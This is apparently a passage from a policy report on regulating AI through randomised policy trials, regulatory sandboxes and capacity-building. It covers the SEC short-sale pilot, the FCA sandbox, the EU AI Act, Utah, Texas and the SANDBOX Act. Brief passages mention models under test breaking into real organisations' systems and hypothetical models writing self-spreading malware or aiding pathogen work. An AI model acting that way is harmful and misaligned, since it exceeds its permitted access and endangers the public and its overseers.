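The advantage disappears if the government cannot reverse a failed trial. In this example, if a failed trial also did lasting damage worth more than about 117, the government should keep the present rule. Listokin thinks policies are hard to reverse mainly because people have spent money adapting to them, and less often because of catastrophe. Both reasons matter for AI. A developer can stop using a reporting form after a year, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Reporting rules are therefore much safer to experiment with than rules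 on releasing weights.

### A trial on the stock market

Most randomised policy trials have concerned welfare, job training or crime. Abramowicz and colleagues describe a rare trial of rules for companies, run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Since the 1930s the SEC had restricted short sales while a share's price was falling. Supporters thought this prevented manipulation, but critics thought it made prices less accurate.

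In 2004 the SEC designed a trial to test the effect of lifting price restrictions on short selling. Officials sorted the roughly 3,000 stocks in the Russell 3000 index by exchange and then by trading volume, and picked every third one, starting with the second. From May 2005 they lifted the restrictions for those stocks only. Companies could not volunteer or refuse, and they could hardly have arranged their place on the list. The selection was not strictly random, but it produced two similar groups.

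Short selling was about 8% lower where the restrictions applied. The gap between buying and selling prices, a common measure of trading costs, was the same in both groups. The SEC's economists concluded that lifting the restrictions had not harmed the market, and in July 2007 the agency abolished them for all stocks.

During the later financial crisis, many companies and politicians blamed short sellers for collapsing share prices. In 2010 the SEC introduced a narrower restriction, which applies only after a stock has fallen 10% in a day. The trial had taken place in a fairly calm market, so it could not show what the old restrictions would have done in a crash. A trial of emergency powers over AI would have the same weakness if no emergency happened during it.

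Abramowicz and colleagues expected courts to accept trials like this one without much difficulty. But in 2020 a federal appeals court struck down another SEC trial, which would have varied the fees that stock exchanges charge. The court held that the agency could not regulate exchanges merely to gather data on whether there was a problem to solve. If Congress wants an AI regulator to run experiments, it should authorize them by statute.

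### The policy product trial

Brennen and Perault propose a hybrid of the policy experiment and the regulatory sandbox, which they call the policy product trial.

| Method | What is new | Existing rules | Brennen and Perault's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy experiment | The rule | Mostly stay in force | Certifying tools that check users' ages |
| Regulatory sandbox | The product | Officials relax some of them | Letting users adjust how a platform filters content |
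| Policy product trial | Both | Officials may relax some while they test a replacement | Chatbots under a limited liability shield |

The chatbot example concerns Section 230, the liability shield for websites. A company loses that protection for content it helped to create, so it probably doesn't cover many chatbot answers, though lawyers disagree. In the trial, an AI company would have protection for answers to users' prompts unless the person suing could show that the company was solely responsible for the content. If a chatbot invented a crime and accused a real person of it, the company could still be liable.

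Perault and Brennen, in *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, provide a model bill that a state could adopt. It works as follows:

1. A company applies to the state's commerce department and pays $1,000. It describes the product, the harm it might do, the data it will collect and the state laws it wants relief from.
2. The department consults the state agencies that regulate the company's business, all of which must agree. It replies within 60 days unless both sides extend the deadline.
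3. The company has 12 months to test the product and can ask for up to 12 more. During the test the state does not enforce its laws on publisher liability, consumer protection, privacy and competition against that product. Federal law and other states' laws still apply.
4. The company tells users that the product is a temporary test, that it may expose them to risk, and that the state does not endorse it.
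5. An audit committee of 11 people from the legislature, state agencies, universities, industry and non-profits collects data and reports to the legislature every year. A company can withhold data only if the committee agrees that sharing it would seriously threaten privacy or security.
6. The programme ends after four years unless the legislature extends it for a fixed period. The department can stop any company's test earlier, for example if it is causing undue harm.

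This would produce useful information, but the bill lacks a comparison group, a hypothesis and a decision rule. Because companies choose whether to apply, finding that participants' chatbots defamed very few people could mean that the shield is harmless or that only careful companies applied. A state could fix much of this cheaply by giving the shield to a randomly chosen half of the qualified applicants in the first year and to the rest in the second. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest randomly dividing volunteers in a similar trial of accounting rules.

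The drafting also needs work. The bill mentions the exception for sole responsibility in its statement of purpose but not in the section that grants relief. It treats a line in the terms of service as a clear warning, although few people read the terms. Companies need not file an interim report until 12 months after they start, when the test may already be over.

### Six developers are too few

Frazier would write randomised trials into the laws that govern AI developers. A law might assign some labs one procedure for testing their models and other labs a different one, and the legislature would later require all labs to use whichever worked better.

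Testing a rule on frontier developers is difficult because there are so few of them. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the logic in 1935 with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so somebody who was only guessing would get them all right one time in 70, or about 1.4% of the time. This figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally want it to be 0.05 or lower.

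Now suppose a regulator assigns six developers by lot, three to a new rule and three to the old one, and scores each developer's safety at the end. The number of possible assignments is:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The best possible result for the new rule is that all three of its developers score higher than all three of the others. If the rule made no difference, chance would still produce this result in one assignment out of 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new rule is better. A legislature should also want to know whether it is worse, which requires a two-sided test. That test counts the opposite result as equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

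The trial can therefore reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05 only if every developer under the new rule outscores every developer under the old one. If the weakest developer under the new rule scores just below the strongest one under the old rule, the p-value doubles to 0.10. If one developer drops out before the draw, there are only ten possible assignments, and the p-value again can't go below 0.10. Even a good rule would usually fail this test. If the rule raises scores by one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between one developer and the average, and scores follow a bell curve, all three developers under the new rule would outscore the others only about 26% of the time.

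A p-value of 0.10 is still evidence, and legislators often act on much weaker evidence. Abramowicz and colleagues note that statisticians have long regarded the usual significance thresholds as arbitrary. But in a test with only six companies, one unusually good safety team could skew the result, and the law for the whole industry would then be based on it.

### What regulators could randomise instead

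A regulator can get more comparisons by randomising something that each developer does many times. If six developers each had four audits over two years, the regulator could choose two of each company's four at random to be surprise audits. There are six ways to do this for each company, and 46,656 ways for all six together. With that many possible assignments, the trial could produce a clear result, at least for those six companies. Its main weakness is that a company caught out by one surprise audit may stay alert, which would make its later announced audits look better too.

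Reporting formats are easier to test. When a developer reports an incident, officials could randomly assign it a short or long form, then compare how soon each form let them warn other companies. This would improve incident reporting, which several states and bills already require, though it would not settle larger questions about AI safety.

Start dates can also vary. If a duty began for one of six developers each quarter, in an order chosen by lot, there would be 720 possible orders, and every company would end up under the same rule. This design suits a rule whose effects appear within weeks. It would not work if all the developers began complying as soon as the law passed.

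Far more businesses use AI than train it. Suppose half of employers give rejected applicants a usable explanation of an automated decision, and a state wants to know whether a standard notice would raise this to 60%. A trial with about 390 employers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If Colorado had started its new law on automated decisions six months early for a randomly chosen half of employers, it would soon have had good evidence of the law's early effects.

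Abramowicz and colleagues advise randomising the smallest unit that does not affect its neighbours. For hiring software this is probably the employer, since a company that has to explain its decisions to some applicants may well do so for all of them. But a trial on employers shows little about whether a developer can control its most capable model. Governments can test rules for ordinary uses of AI better than rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

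### Objections to experimenting with law

A developer randomly assigned the stricter rule pays costs that its rivals avoid. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin condemned what he called checkerboard statutes, such as a law that bans abortion only for women born in even years. He thought a state that passes such a law as a compromise must rely on a principle for one group and reject it for the other. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that in an experiment a single principle, the need to learn, justifies the treatment of both groups.

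American courts have mostly agreed. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a welfare experiment that covered only parts of New York, reasoning that a state need not choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere at once. De Andrade and colleagues report that Germany's Constitutional Court has accepted a temporary exception in an elderly care law for a similar reason. A trial is still unfair to a company that loses customers to a rival under lighter rules. A regulator can reduce the unfairness by keeping trials short or by paying the extra costs.

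Consent is a harder problem. Doctors need a patient's agreement before enrolling them in a trial, while a government can make people follow a law they voted against. Abramowicz and colleagues conclude that if a state may impose a rule on everyone, it may impose it on a few chosen at random. This argument works fairly well for companies but less well for bystanders. If a chatbot defames someone during an experiment with a liability rule, that person may lose the right to sue despite never having used the product. The state could require participating companies to pay into a fund to compensate such people.

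Companies may also behave unusually well while officials are watching. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers' output reportedly rose for a while after almost any change in the lighting, though later researchers have questioned whether it did. A single firm has little reason to behave better for a trial with thousands of participants, because it can barely affect the result, but each developer in a trial of six would know that it could change the outcome. Surprise audits help, as do measures that companies do not control, such as incidents that outsiders discover.

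Companies may respond to a temporary rule with temporary measures. A developer that has to maintain an internal safety team for one year may hire contractors and let them go afterwards. Abramowicz and colleagues recommend running their proposed trial of accounting rules for up to several years, because companies will not rebuild their systems for a shorter trial. In several years, however, a frontier developer will have replaced its models more than once.

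Politicians may ignore a result they dislike. Listokin adds that they have reason to avoid trials altogether, since voters may punish a failure even when the government learned from it. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest writing the law so that a rule continues only if it passes its test. Legislators who disagree about the rule's effects could then all vote for the trial, each expecting the result to support their view.

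Congress did something similar in 2003, when it told Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to test services for the chronically ill in randomised trials and expand them only if they worked. Regular phone calls from nurses did not save enough money, so Medicare did not expand the scheme. AI safety has no measure as simple as a medical bill. If a law depended on one number, such as reported incidents, companies would have a strong incentive to improve that number without reducing the danger.

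The most serious objection is that some harms are too rare or too severe to wait for. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under the old rule and a 0.5% chance under the new one. With three developers in each group for two years, there is a 91% chance that no catastrophe happens in either group, in which case the trial provides no evidence about the harm that matters most. In the other 9% of cases, the evidence comes only after at least one catastrophe has happened.

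Regulators can instead measure steps that should make a disaster less likely. They could plant known flaws in a test copy of a model and see which kind of audit finds more of them, or time how long companies take to fix a reported weakness. No short trial can prove that finding planted flaws makes a catastrophe less likely, so someone still has to argue for that link. Regulators also should not test everything. Abramowicz and colleagues would not run a randomised trial of parachutes, because people already know that parachutes work. Similarly, a government would struggle to justify leaving the weights of half of all dangerous models unprotected for the sake of a comparison.

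## Regulatory sandboxes

In June 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began taking applications for the first regulatory sandbox. A sandbox tests a product rather than a policy. A company offers something new to a limited number of real customers, while a regulator supervises and either explains the existing rules or relaxes some of them.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea of regulatory sandboxes to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who took clinical trials of medicines as his model. The resemblance is loose, because most sandboxes have no comparison group like the patients in a trial who don't get the medicine.

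### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, the paper that proposed the scheme, gave the example of robo-advice, in which software recommends investments. A firm could offer its software to a small group of customers, with a safeguard between the recommendation and the purchase. A test of this kind goes through six stages:

1. The company applies. The FCA asks whether the product is genuinely new, whether it falls within British financial services, whether it would benefit consumers, whether it is ready to test, and whether the firm needs a sandbox at all.
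2. The regulator selects. In roughly its first year the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 reached testing, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned in year one*.
3. The two sides agree on safeguards for that particular test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* mentions extra capital, attempts to break into a firm's computer systems, and a qualified adviser's review of what the software recommended.
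4. The regulator offers help. The FCA can give individual guidance, grant a restricted licence, waive a rule, or write a letter promising not to take enforcement action.
5. The company runs the test and reports to the regulator. Tests last anywhere from three months to two years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.
6. The company leaves, and must then obey all the ordinary rules. The regulator often writes a report on what it learned, which it may publish or share only within government.

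Many governments have copied this sequence. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, including 31 national ones that focus on AI.

### Advice and waivers

In some sandboxes, regulators only give advice and leave every law in force. In 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. European law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, which is difficult with a tool that accepts whatever people type. The CNIL recommended standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal details, and filters that block sensitive terms. Organisations that hadn't taken part could also use this advice.

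Other sandboxes suspend rules. A waiver removes a duty during the test. A no-action letter leaves the duty in place and only commits the regulator not to punish a breach, so a customer who loses money may still be able to sue.

A regulator can normally waive only its own rules, or those that a statute allows it to waive. In 2016 the FCA could relax parts of its rulebook, but not an Act of Parliament or the EU financial law that then applied in Britain. One authority also cannot bind another. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with relief from Utah's laws is still subject to federal law and California's laws. An AI company therefore seldom gets relief from every law that obstructs it, and the sandbox may not be able to waive the laws it most wants to escape.

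### What the British evidence measured

The FCA reported that about 90% of the firms in its first group that finished testing had moved towards a wider launch. But it had admitted only firms that were ready to test, and many of them would probably have launched anyway. Some applicants also got stuck at the licensing stage. Small start-ups found it hard to qualify as insurers or trading venues, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its Regulatory Sandbox* (2017).

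Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, provide better evidence. They collected data on how much British financial technology firms inside and outside the sandbox raised between 2014 and mid-2019. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, they could compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change over the same months at similar firms that had not entered. This removes the effects of lasting differences between firms, such as a better-connected founder, and of events that affect all of them, such as an industry boom.

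Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. That 50% is a relative increase, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given quarter would go to 15%. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. Firms whose chief executives had no background in financial regulation seem to have gained most, which suggests that the FCA's case officers gave useful help and that investors were not merely responding to a firm's admission to the sandbox.

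The comparison cannot remove every difference. A firm applies to a sandbox when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it is likely to look for money, so some of the increase might have happened without the FCA. Capital also measures what investors expect to earn, and a product with hidden fees can attract investment. The study did not measure whether customers got better advice or paid less, or whether sandbox firms drew investment away from equally good firms outside.

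It also did not test whether the FCA wrote better rules as a result, the benefit that matters most for the pacing problem. Buscemi and colleagues cite law professor Hilary Allen's 2025 review of a decade of financial sandboxes, which found little evidence that gains for participating firms had improved regulation more broadly. They conclude that a sandbox has to set its objectives beforehand, keep its negative results, and have a way to get its findings to the people who write the rules.

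### The European Union's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other states. Amendments in 2026 moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Article 58 sets the terms of access. Small firms and start-ups get priority and generally pay nothing.

These sandboxes mostly give guidance. A company agrees on a plan with a national authority, then develops and tests its system under the authority's supervision, sometimes with real users. A participant that follows the plan in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. Consumer protection, data protection and product safety law also still apply. The authority can suspend or end the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

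Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a sandbox can relax the Act's requirements. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, think authorities may let a company phase in some duties, such as record-keeping. Ahern thinks the better reading is that the requirements still apply and only the fines are lifted. This disagreement leaves companies unsure which rules they must follow while in a sandbox.

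When a company leaves the sandbox, it gets an exit report. The bodies that certify products must take the report into account favourably, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities would treat the system as lawful unless somebody showed otherwise. A company can get that presumption by following official technical standards. Ahern doubts that many companies will apply, because they would have to show confidential details to officials with enforcement powers and would leave without a certificate. Once the standards are ready, a well-funded company may prefer to follow them and skip the sandbox. A small company that can't work out what "robust" means for its product has more to gain from taking part.

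She also expects national sandboxes to interpret the Act differently, which would lead companies to choose the most lenient one. Some divergence is certain with up to 27 authorities learning the same subject at once, and sharing exit reports would be the obvious way to limit it.

### Utah, Texas and the AI Growth Lab

Utah's AI laboratory, run by the state's Office of AI Policy, can give a company up to two years of what it calls regulatory mitigation. The company may get an exemption from state rules, a cap on fines, or time to correct a violation before any penalty. ElizaChat, an early participant that makes a mental health app for teenagers, got time to correct violations.

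In a bolder agreement, Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, which normally requires a doctor. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the company for one year when it renews any of 192 low-risk drugs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). Patients still see a doctor for a new prescription, and laws on health privacy and cybersecurity still apply.

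Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software works alone. Suppose it gets all 250 right. Its true error rate could still be about 1.2%, since software that bad has a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

That would mean 12 mistakes in every thousand renewals. Most of them might be harmless for a low-risk drug, but the initial check cannot show this, and Utah will need good records from the rest of the year. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the agreement but gives no figures on errors, complaints or savings.

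The clearest result of Utah's laboratory so far is the state's 2025 law restricting mental health chatbots, which the legislature passed after the laboratory studied them. This suggests that a sandbox can lead to new rules as well as deregulation, although the law came from that study rather than from a record of what happened under a waiver.

Texas created a sandbox in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from any agency whose rules it wants waived. It can then test a system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, and must report every quarter. Texas cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions, such as those on developing AI to encourage suicide or produce sexual images of children. This limit seems sensible, because a company with a legitimate product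 has no need to test those uses on the public.

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let companies test AI under temporarily modified rules in areas such as healthcare, transport and professional services. It asked whether central government or individual regulators should run the lab. The Financial Conduct Authority can relax its own rules, but the Growth Lab is meant to modify requirements in legislation as well, so Parliament would have to grant the power. The government said the lab would not relax consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property rights. Those exclusions protect the public, but they also narrow the programme, since many of the rules that delay a medical device or a driverless vehicle are safety rules.

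### The American consumer finance programme

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried two similar schemes. In September 2019 it revised its policy on no-action letters and opened a Compliance Assistance Sandbox, which could protect a company from liability under parts of three laws on lending and electronic payments. Approval normally lasted two years, and only a few companies took part.

One was Payactiv, which lets workers draw wages before payday. In 2022 the bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval because the company had wrongly suggested in public that the bureau endorsed its products. Payactiv then asked to leave so it could change its fees. Customers who read that a federal regulator has approved a company are unlikely to ask which provisions the approval covers.

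Another was Upstart, which uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The bureau gave it a no-action letter on discrimination law in return for data. In 2019 the bureau published the company's results: its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower for those approved. The figures came from Upstart's own comparison, but they cover outcomes for borrowers, which the British funding study did not measure. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement because it wanted to change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. An approval that covers one version of a model stops being useful once the company updates the model, which AI companies do often.

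The bureau ended both policies in September 2022 after concluding that they did not encourage innovation that benefited consumers and that the public had too little say in its decisions. The policies had so few participants that the bureau could not have learned much about whether they encouraged such innovation.

### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a much larger federal programme. He introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) on 10 September 2025. Any company whose product uses AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules. The application would work as follows:

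1. The company lists each rule it wants waived or changed, describes the risks, and explains why the benefits are greater.
2. Within 14 days the office's director sends the application to every agency responsible for one of those rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it does not answer, the director presumes that it has no objection.
4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who can approve the waiver anyway.
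5. The waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must agree to each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its terms.

The bill covers agency rules and guidance, including rules that statutes require, but not the statutes themselves. A company would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours and tell the public that the product is a test. Customers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages, better protection than the consumer bureau's sandbox gave.

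Some of the drafting weakens these safeguards. The bill directs agencies to consider the "risk of economic damage" but defines it as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, which would not cover a borrower overcharged by an AI lender. An agency could still object that the lender's conduct was unfair or deceptive, but some bad loans involve neither kind of conduct. Under the 90-day default, an agency that has lost staff could also waive a rule by failing to read the application in time, and the bill sets no limit on how many rules a company may list.

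| Programme | Who decides | Relief | Longest period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | The FCA | Guidance, restricted licences, waivers of its own rules | Usually up to six months | Running since 2016 |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | National authorities | Guidance, and no fines under the Act for good-faith participants | Set in each plan | Required by 2 August 2027 |
| Utah's AI laboratory | The Office of AI Policy | Exemptions from state rules, capped fines, time to correct violations | Two years | Running |
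| Texas | The Department of Information Resources and the agency concerned | Relief from state licensing and other rules | 36 months, or longer for good cause | In law since January 2026 |
| AI Growth Lab | Ministers or regulators | Modified rules in chosen sectors | Not fixed in the proposal | Proposed in October 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act | Federal agencies, though the White House can overrule a refusal | Waivers of federal rules | Ten years | Not enacted |

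Cruz's bill will lapse with the present Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Another federal proposal, in the CLARITY Act, has also stalled. This cryptocurrency markets bill would create "AI Innovation Labs" in which financial firms could test AI under relaxed rules. A coalition of 78 organisations asked the Senate in August 2026 to remove the labs from the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). In September, the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up the bill, which was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*.

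### A route to repeal

The bill's waivers would be temporary, but they could lead to permanent changes in the rules. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. Congress would vote under a fast procedure, with ten legislative days for a House committee to act and two hours of debate in the full House. The director could add any other rule he thought Congress should repeal, "for any reason". He would also have to explain why Congress should change the rules that agencies had refused to waive.

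Cruz promises developers room to experiment "within a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the bill, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The announcement adds that the results would help legislators keep regulation up to date with technology, and cites Utah and the more than fifty countries with financial sandboxes as precedents. There is a good argument for this approach, since agencies rarely look for obsolete rules, and a company that has operated safely without a particular rule for two years has produced better evidence on whether it is needed than most reviews of old regulations do.

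*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. The bill's text largely supports this description. A rule can reach the repeal list even if nobody has tested what happens without it. Companies would have to report unexpected risks, but nothing in the bill requires the director to recommend a new rule when a test goes badly. At least one supporter welcomes the deregulation that critics fear. In *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, Americans for Tax Reform looks forward to "a list of every dumb rule standing in the way".

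Supporters of sandboxes have objected too. Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, argues that a sandbox exists mainly so that regulators can learn, and that this bill concentrates on creating jobs. The bill's statement of purpose lists products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, but not learning. Congress could correct this fairly easily by limiting the repeal list to rules that companies had operated without, requiring comparable data from similar companies that got no waiver, and having the director report where a test had shown that a rule should be stricter.

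### Who benefits and who carries the risk

Supporters say that sandboxes help small firms most, since large banks already employ lawyers who can explain the rules. The British evidence fits this, since inexperienced executives seem to have gained a lot. But a sandbox reaches few firms, and its staff spend a lot of time on each. Ahern notes that advice services open to everyone can help many more small firms, and sooner. The FCA runs both, but a government with money for only one should probably start with advice.

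Selecting a few firms can also lead to favouritism, since a company with a waiver can sell a product that its rivals may not. Goodwin warns in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the SANDBOX Act would let a White House office hand out exemptions as political favours. The danger is greater than in Utah because the official who could overrule an agency works for the president. The bill partly addresses this by letting any company ask to use a waiver on the same terms if the director applied for it himself and got it. Making all waivers available in this way would give officials much less opportunity to favour particular companies. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests something similar for Utah, where waivers could eventually go to any product that meets a published performance standard.

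Customers carry most of the risk of a failed test. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says the SANDBOX Act "treats Americans as test subjects". The bill requires companies to warn their customers, but a notice on a website does little for people who never visit it, or for job applicants who don't know that an AI system was involved in rejecting them. Americans for Financial Reform's *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026) makes a related complaint that the labs in the CLARITY Act would encourage regulators to approve broad exemptions with few safeguards.

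The usual safeguards work when the regulator can measure the harm in money. If a robo-adviser may take on 500 customers and invest at most £1,000 for each, the customers cannot lose more than £500,000 in total, and the regulator can make the firm hold that much in reserve. Physical injury is harder to cover this way, and discrimination is harder still because the people affected often never find out.

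### Frontier models

A sandbox is useful when an existing rule blocks a product and the regulator can keep the harm from a failed test small. Frontier models in the United States mostly meet neither condition.

American developers need no federal licence to release a model, so a federal sandbox would have little to waive. Suspending the reporting duties in state laws such as California's SB 53 would not let anybody test a product that is now illegal, and would cut off the information a sandbox is supposed to produce. Most of the rules that hinder AI apply to the businesses that use it. For example, when the White House asked which federal rules were holding AI back, the US Chamber of Commerce named a requirement on lenders, according to Lawfare.

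Limits on the number of customers also give little protection. If one of 500 approved users gets a model to write malware that spreads by itself, the damage is not confined to those 500 users. Harm can also spread without a malicious user, as Anthropic's four reported break-ins showed. Ending a test after a year does not bring back weights the developer has published.

Sandboxes would fit better if Congress required a licence. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a regulator could borrow the FCA's restricted licence and let a developer supply a new model to a few vetted organisations, such as hospitals or electricity companies, before deciding on general release. Unlike the voluntary early access in the June 2026 executive order, a restricted licence could set written conditions, require incident reports, and make wider release depend on the results. It would also add a restriction rather than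 remove one, as the SANDBOX Act would. It would still do little about models that are dangerous inside the company.

Regulators can also use ordinary sandboxes for products built on frontier models, such as software that renews prescriptions or screens tenants. The harms from these products are more familiar, and the sector's regulator knows how to measure them. The sandbox agreement should name the model version being tested and require a new check when the developer replaces it. Otherwise a company could finish a successful one-year trial with a product that runs on a model nobody had tested.

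## Whether building capacity justifies delaying binding rules

Trials, sandboxes and expiry dates help a government that is ready to write rules. A government could instead put off most rules and spend the next few years preparing to write them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the staff, information and legal authority to regulate it well later, if that proves necessary.

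The proposal assumes that AI at least as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that takes years. The word "radical" refers to the effort involved, since the proposal would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation.

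Their main recommendations are:

- **Information:** developers publish their safety policies, report more sensitive details to a federal agency, and later undergo audits.
- **Whistleblowers:** a federal law protects anyone at a developer who reports a serious danger. California's SB 53 covers only staff whose job involves catastrophic risk.
- **Sharing:** agencies set up secure channels with one another and with allied governments before an emergency.
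- **Testing:** Congress funds CAISI and gives it a basis in statute.
- **Security:** the government writes standards for protecting model weights, and may require its contractors to meet them.
- **Hiring:** agencies recruit more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve corps from industry for emergencies.
- **Flexible rules:** agencies can update definitions, and some duties begin only when a trigger occurs.
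- **Preemption:** Congress displaces state laws only after deciding what federal policy should be.

Several of these would bind companies immediately, but Winter and Bullock want to postpone restrictions on what developers may build or release, such as a licensing system.

### What an option is worth

An option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. A builder might pay a landowner to hold a field for a year while the builder finds out whether a railway station will open nearby. If it won't, the builder loses the fee but avoids buying a useless field. For a government, the fee is the cost of preparing.

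Take a government that sees a 50% chance that future models will cause harm worth 100 unless it licenses them. Licensing costs 30 in lost innovation and is hard to repeal. Preparing costs 2. The expected costs are:

- license now: 30
- never license: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- prepare, and license only if the danger proves real: 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 17

The last figure assumes that the government learns of the danger in time and then acts. If *p* is the chance that both happen, the cost of preparing becomes:

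2 + 0.5 × (30p + 100(1 − p)) = 52 − 35p

Preparing then has a lower expected cost than licensing now only if *p* is above about 63%. If there is an 80% chance of timely warning and a 70% chance that the government acts on it, *p* is only 56%. But if an early licensing law has only an 80% chance of preventing the harm, its expected cost rises to 40, and preparing has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above about 34%.

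The case for waiting therefore rests on four premises:

1. Early rules are likely to be wrong.
2. Building capacity costs little and barely slows innovation.
3. Warning will come before irreversible harm.
4. The government will act when warned.

### Early mistakes and the cost of preparing

Winter and Bullock support the first premise with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer soon made the act mostly obsolete. They also cite SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

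Frazier, in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, adds the case of the steamboat. Congress considered acting on steamboat safety in 1824 but dropped the idea, partly because the House thought it knew too little. By the time Congress passed a law in 1838, steamboat accidents had killed about 2,400 people. The law concentrated on the engineers who ran the boats, although many of the explosions came from faulty boilers, and the mistake took another 14 years to correct. The Franklin Institute, a research body in Philadelphia, had identified the boilers as the problem, but its work did not reach Congress. Waiting from 1824 to 1838 had not produced a good law because Congress had not built a way to learn.

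The first premise is sound for detailed technical rules but weaker for a duty to report stolen weights, which legislators can write without predicting how AI will develop.

The second premise is stronger. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a rule the Commerce Department proposed during Biden's presidency, about five companies would each have emailed the department every few months. Audits cost more. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, compare such duties to federal environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each and whose benefits nobody has measured well. Information is also wasted on an agency that can't interpret it, which is a reason to hire the experts by the time the reports start arriving.

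Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the spending a thousand times over. That depends on the size of the impact, and their reasoning doesn't help in choosing between two programmes that might each do some good. They also don't consider that if Congress passes only one major AI law in the next few years, a law that builds capacity may take the place of one that restricts dangerous models.

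### Warning and action

The security incidents of 2026 are some evidence for the third premise. Models under test broke into real organisations' systems, and developers and officials learned of the break-ins before anything catastrophic happened. But outsiders could detect these failures. If a model gave a terrorist the missing step in making a pathogen, there might be no smaller accident beforehand.

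Warnings also have to come early enough to act on. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fear that AI will soon be able to train a more powerful successor by itself, perhaps as early as the summer of 2027. If that happened, the gap between a worrying test result and a much more capable model could shrink to weeks. There is also evidence against such a short timeline. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

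Winter and Bullock's own examples weaken their case. To show that institutions handle exponential growth badly, they note that epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 and that the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for more than a decade. Both had data and expertise but still misread the trend.

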